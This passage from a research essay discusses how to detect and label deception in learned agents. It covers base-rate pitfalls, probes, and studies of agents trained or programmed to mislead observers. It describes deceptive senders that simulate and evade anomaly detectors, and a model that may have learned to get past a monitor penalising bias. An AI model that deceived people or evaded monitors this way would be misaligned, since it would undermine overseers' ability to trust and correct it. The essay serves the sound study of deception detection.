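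A MuZero agent trained only to charge batteries would be an easy test case because it would have no reason to forecast the observer's choice. A Dreamer agent, which has to predict what it will see the observer do, would be a harder one, as would a MuZero agent whose reward depends on the observer in other rounds.

Mixed motives are harder to handle. Suppose the agent earns both rewards, one for the charge and one for an empty box. The hidden move is then worth 2 and the open move 0.8. Guaranteeing that the observer opens the left box raises the open move to 1.8, or 1.9 with the bonus, so the agent still hides the move and looks as innocent as the charging agent. Ward and colleagues describe a similar case, a donor who wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, but would keep her money if she could have only one of these. Under their fuller definition, an agent intends the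 outcomes in a smallest set that, once guaranteed, makes the alternative just as good. For the agent with mixed motives, that set contains both the full charge and the observer's choice. For the charging agent, guaranteeing the charge is enough. The investigator therefore has to vary the two rewards together as well as separately.

### How the errors combine

If each of the three readings is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of episodes. The errors probably aren't independent, because an imagined state that has become unrealistic could make every reading taken from it wrong. The figure could range from 70%, if no two errors ever occur in the same episode, to 90%, if all three always occur together.

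The rate of false alarms depends on what the innocent episodes are like. Suppose the investigator declares deception only when all three readings are positive, and each reading is right 90% of the time whether its condition holds or not:

| Episode | Conditions that hold | Chance of a verdict of deception |
|---|---|---|
| The deceiver | All three | 72.9% |
| The charging agent | The agent knows the truth and foresees the false belief | 8.1% |
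| An agent that wrongly thinks the object is still on the left | It foresees the observer's belief only | 0.9% |
| An agent alone with the boxes | None | 0.1% |

The first two readings don't prevent a false verdict of deception for the charging agent, because both are correctly positive. If 1% of episodes are deceptive, only about 8% of the verdicts of deception are right when all the other episodes are like the charging agent's, compared with about 88% when the others involve agents alone with the boxes. An evaluation that leaves out near misses can therefore greatly overstate how often a verdict of deception is right.

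Even a better test would raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a test catches 95% of deceptive episodes (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of innocent ones (its specificity). Among 10,000 episodes, of which 100 are deceptive, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. That share would be 68% if one episode in ten were deceptive, and 2% if one in a thousand were.

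Polygraph screening has the same difficulty. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the frequency of errors depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate of deception. The report estimates that if at most one person in 1,000 is a major security risk, screening would flag at least hundreds of honest people for each spy or terrorist caught, even under optimistic assumptions about accuracy.

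*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on impersonation fraud, recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are correct, over a plausible range of base rates. The more usual score, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. The paper also suggests checking only important decisions, where deception should be more common. For the boxes, the investigator could test only the moments when the agent can affect what the observer sees. If these included all 100 deceptive episodes but only a tenth of the innocent ones, precision would rise from 16% to 66%.

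Two independent alarms would raise the probability of deception from 16% to 78%. Repeating the test helps less than that, because the network and the scene are nearly the same each time, so a probe that misreads the charging agent in one round will probably misread it in the next. Testing agents with different starting weights, or using a different kind of evidence, would help more.

### The problem of labelling deception

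All these figures depend on assumed error rates. Measuring the actual rates requires episodes that an experimenter already knows to be deceptive or innocent, and Smith and colleagues argue that language model researchers don't have enough of these. Some of their reasons apply much less to an agent with two boxes.

Role-play can make it unclear whether a false statement is deceptive. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, a model plays a guard who assures the President after a breach that secret documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions describing its rigid posture and steady voice. It may well have been writing fiction, with no intention of misleading anyone. This ambiguity doesn't arise for the agent with the boxes, because it isn't asked to play a character.

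Another difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, in which case its false statements were not lies. In a simulation, the experimenter controls every observation and knows exactly where the object is. The experimenter still has to decode the agent's own belief, but can check the result by rewarding the agent for fetching the object.

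Smith and colleagues also point out that beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so someone who knows two of them can often make a good guess at the third. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and its actions in conversation are only more statements. The agent with the boxes, by contrast, moves simulated objects, and its reward is known.

Knowing the reward still isn't enough to know what the agent learned to want. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that other researchers trained to collect a coin in the video game *CoinRun*. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the experimenters put it directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end, so the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route when the coin was moved. Similarly, an agent with the boxes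 could have learned only to respond to the shutter.

A small world may make it harder to tell strategic deception from a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a language model that learned to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically. The reward favoured the bias, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model might have been planning to get past the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training environment was so narrow. An environment with two boxes and a shutter is narrower still. An agent trained there can do well with very few rules, so a rewarded hidden move is a poor label for strategic deception unless the agent has also had to cope with many kinds of observer.

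Researchers can sometimes label a language model's deception from its written reasoning, which may include a plan to deceive. Agents without language produce no such reasoning, and Smith and colleagues doubt that this method will remain reliable even for language models. The alternative is to build agents whose deception is known from how they were made.

### Bayesian belief manipulation

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) built the observer's belief into the reward. The main scenario of its game, Rescue the General, has four blue players, one red and one green. Blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red player tries to find and shoot the general, and the green player collects wood. Players see only a few tiles around them, and only the red player can see the others' roles.

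A red player therefore gives itself away by acting as only a red player would. For each observer, the method estimates the Bayes factor by which an action $a$ would change the observer's belief in the player's true role:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_*(a \mid \hat h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid \hat h)\, P(z)}$$

Here $\pi_z$ is the policy of a player with role $z$, and $\pi_*$ is the policy for the true role. $P(z)$ is the player's estimate of the probability that the observer assigns to role $z$. The term $\hat h$ is the player's estimate of what the observer thinks the player has seen. It matters because shooting towards the general looks suspicious only to someone who thinks the shooter knows the general is there. The player receives a bonus of $-\log \rho$ on top of the ordinary reward.

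Suppose a blue observer thinks a player is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. If red players would fire a shot in this situation with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.1, then $\rho$ = 0.6/0.2 = 3. The observer's probability for red rises to 0.6, and the bonus is −1.10. If red and blue players would walk up to a tree with probability 0.1 and green players with probability 0.6, then $\rho$ = 0.5. The probability for red falls to 0.1, and the bonus is 0.69. If the observer is already certain of the role, the action doesn't change its belief, so $\rho$ is 1 and the bonus is 0.

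Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents in which red received this bonus and four in which nobody did. They set its size so that it supplied about a quarter of red's reward. At the end of training, the results were:

| | Red received the bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.617 ± 0.08 | 0.707 ± 0.07 |
| Red's score | −7.21 ± 0.58 | −8.71 ± 0.04 |

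Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who knew its own role and otherwise just counted the players on each team would average 0.659. They conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing of the game. That conclusion may be too strong, because both 95% intervals include 0.659, and a simple count for a game with all six players gives a geometric average of only about 0.45. The comparison between the two groups is more useful, though their intervals also overlap.

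Red's improvement of 1.5 points is statistically significant but small on a scale from −10 to 10, and it appeared only at the end of training. Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, but green learned to deceive even though it was not rewarded for doing so. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that when red pretended to be green, blue became hostile to green players, who then had to hide their role. An experimenter who labelled every unrewarded player "honest" would have mislabelled green.

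The red players may not be ideal known deceivers, even though their reward includes an estimate of what others believe. That estimate came from a separate deception module with its own weights, which learned to predict what the other players thought of the agent. Aitchison and colleagues discarded the module after training. The network that chose the actions saw only the player's local observations, and it could have learned which actions earned a bonus in which situations without computing anyone's belief.

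Neither the policy network nor the deception module was a world model. Training gave the policy network some incentive to keep information about observers, because it also learned to predict its future bonuses, which depend on what observers already believe. Whether it kept any is an open question. If a probe found no nested belief there, the result could be correct, so it would be a mistake to count it as a missed case of deception. A probe on the deception module would almost certainly succeed, but only because the module was trained to output what the probe was looking for.

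*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* has a similar strength and weakness. Its observer is a neural network that sees the first part of each journey and assigns a probability to every possible destination. The experimenter therefore has an exact record of the observer's beliefs. The observer then learns from the complete route and the true destination, and the agent receives the observer's prediction as feedback. Because the observer keeps learning, an agent with one fixed trick will eventually fail. However, the agent adapts by changing its weights between episodes, so it might just replace one habit with another.

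### Deceivers with an explicit model of the observer

The clearest positive controls are agents that calculate the observer's belief as part of choosing an action. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender either makes random offers or is one of two self-interested types. Refusing a low offer may lead a self-interested sender to offer more, but it doesn't change what a random sender offers, so a receiver facing a random sender should accept any offer.

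The deceptive sender is self-interested but poses as random. It simulates how the receiver would update its belief and respond to each possible offer, and uses the results to value its actions. It opens with a generous offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver remains convinced that the sender is random, since a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. On average, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its type.

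Alon and colleagues count a belief as false if the receiver thinks some other type is at least as probable as the true one. Taken literally, this definition includes a receiver who has no opinion yet and gives every type the same probability. This does not affect the main result, because the receiver favoured "random" throughout the game.

All three readings can be checked against known values here, because the sender's program contains the sender's type, its estimate of the receiver's belief and the values it calculated from that estimate. An experimenter can change the estimate, recompute the values and see exactly how the choice depends on it. An easy negative control is to play back a recording of the same offers. The recording misleads the receiver just as well but involves no forecast, so a test that classifies both senders as deceptive is responding to behaviour.

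This sender is a limited test case because it is a planning program, with no learned latent state to probe. An experimenter could scramble its variables into a long vector, mix in irrelevant numbers, and check whether the probes recover the right variables. That would be a sensible trial run, but a trained network may store a forecast quite differently. Training a network to imitate the sender wouldn't solve this either, because the network might learn the pattern of offers without the reasoning behind it.

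*Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) provides a second explicit model, in which the defender of a computer network keeps updating its estimate of an attacker's beliefs. Testing a method on both models would at least show whether it works outside the game on which it was developed.

Alon and colleagues mainly study a defence in which the receiver checks whether the offers and the total reward look typical of the supposed sender, and stops cooperating if they don't. In one setting, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. Stricter settings also made the receiver stop cooperating with senders that really were random. But the deceptive sender could simulate the check too, and varied its offers to avoid triggering it. Error rates measured on deceivers that had never faced a detector may therefore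 underestimate the errors on agents that have trained against one.

Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test a detector without labelling individual episodes. Two equally capable players play a game that rewards lying, and only one gets the detector. If that player wins more than half the games, the detector is useful. They warn that in Werewolf, another game of hidden roles, a detector could do well just by learning to recognise the werewolves. The two boxes have the same flaw in an extreme form, because an observer with a probe for the object's location would find the object every time, without any information about what the agent expected the observer to believe.
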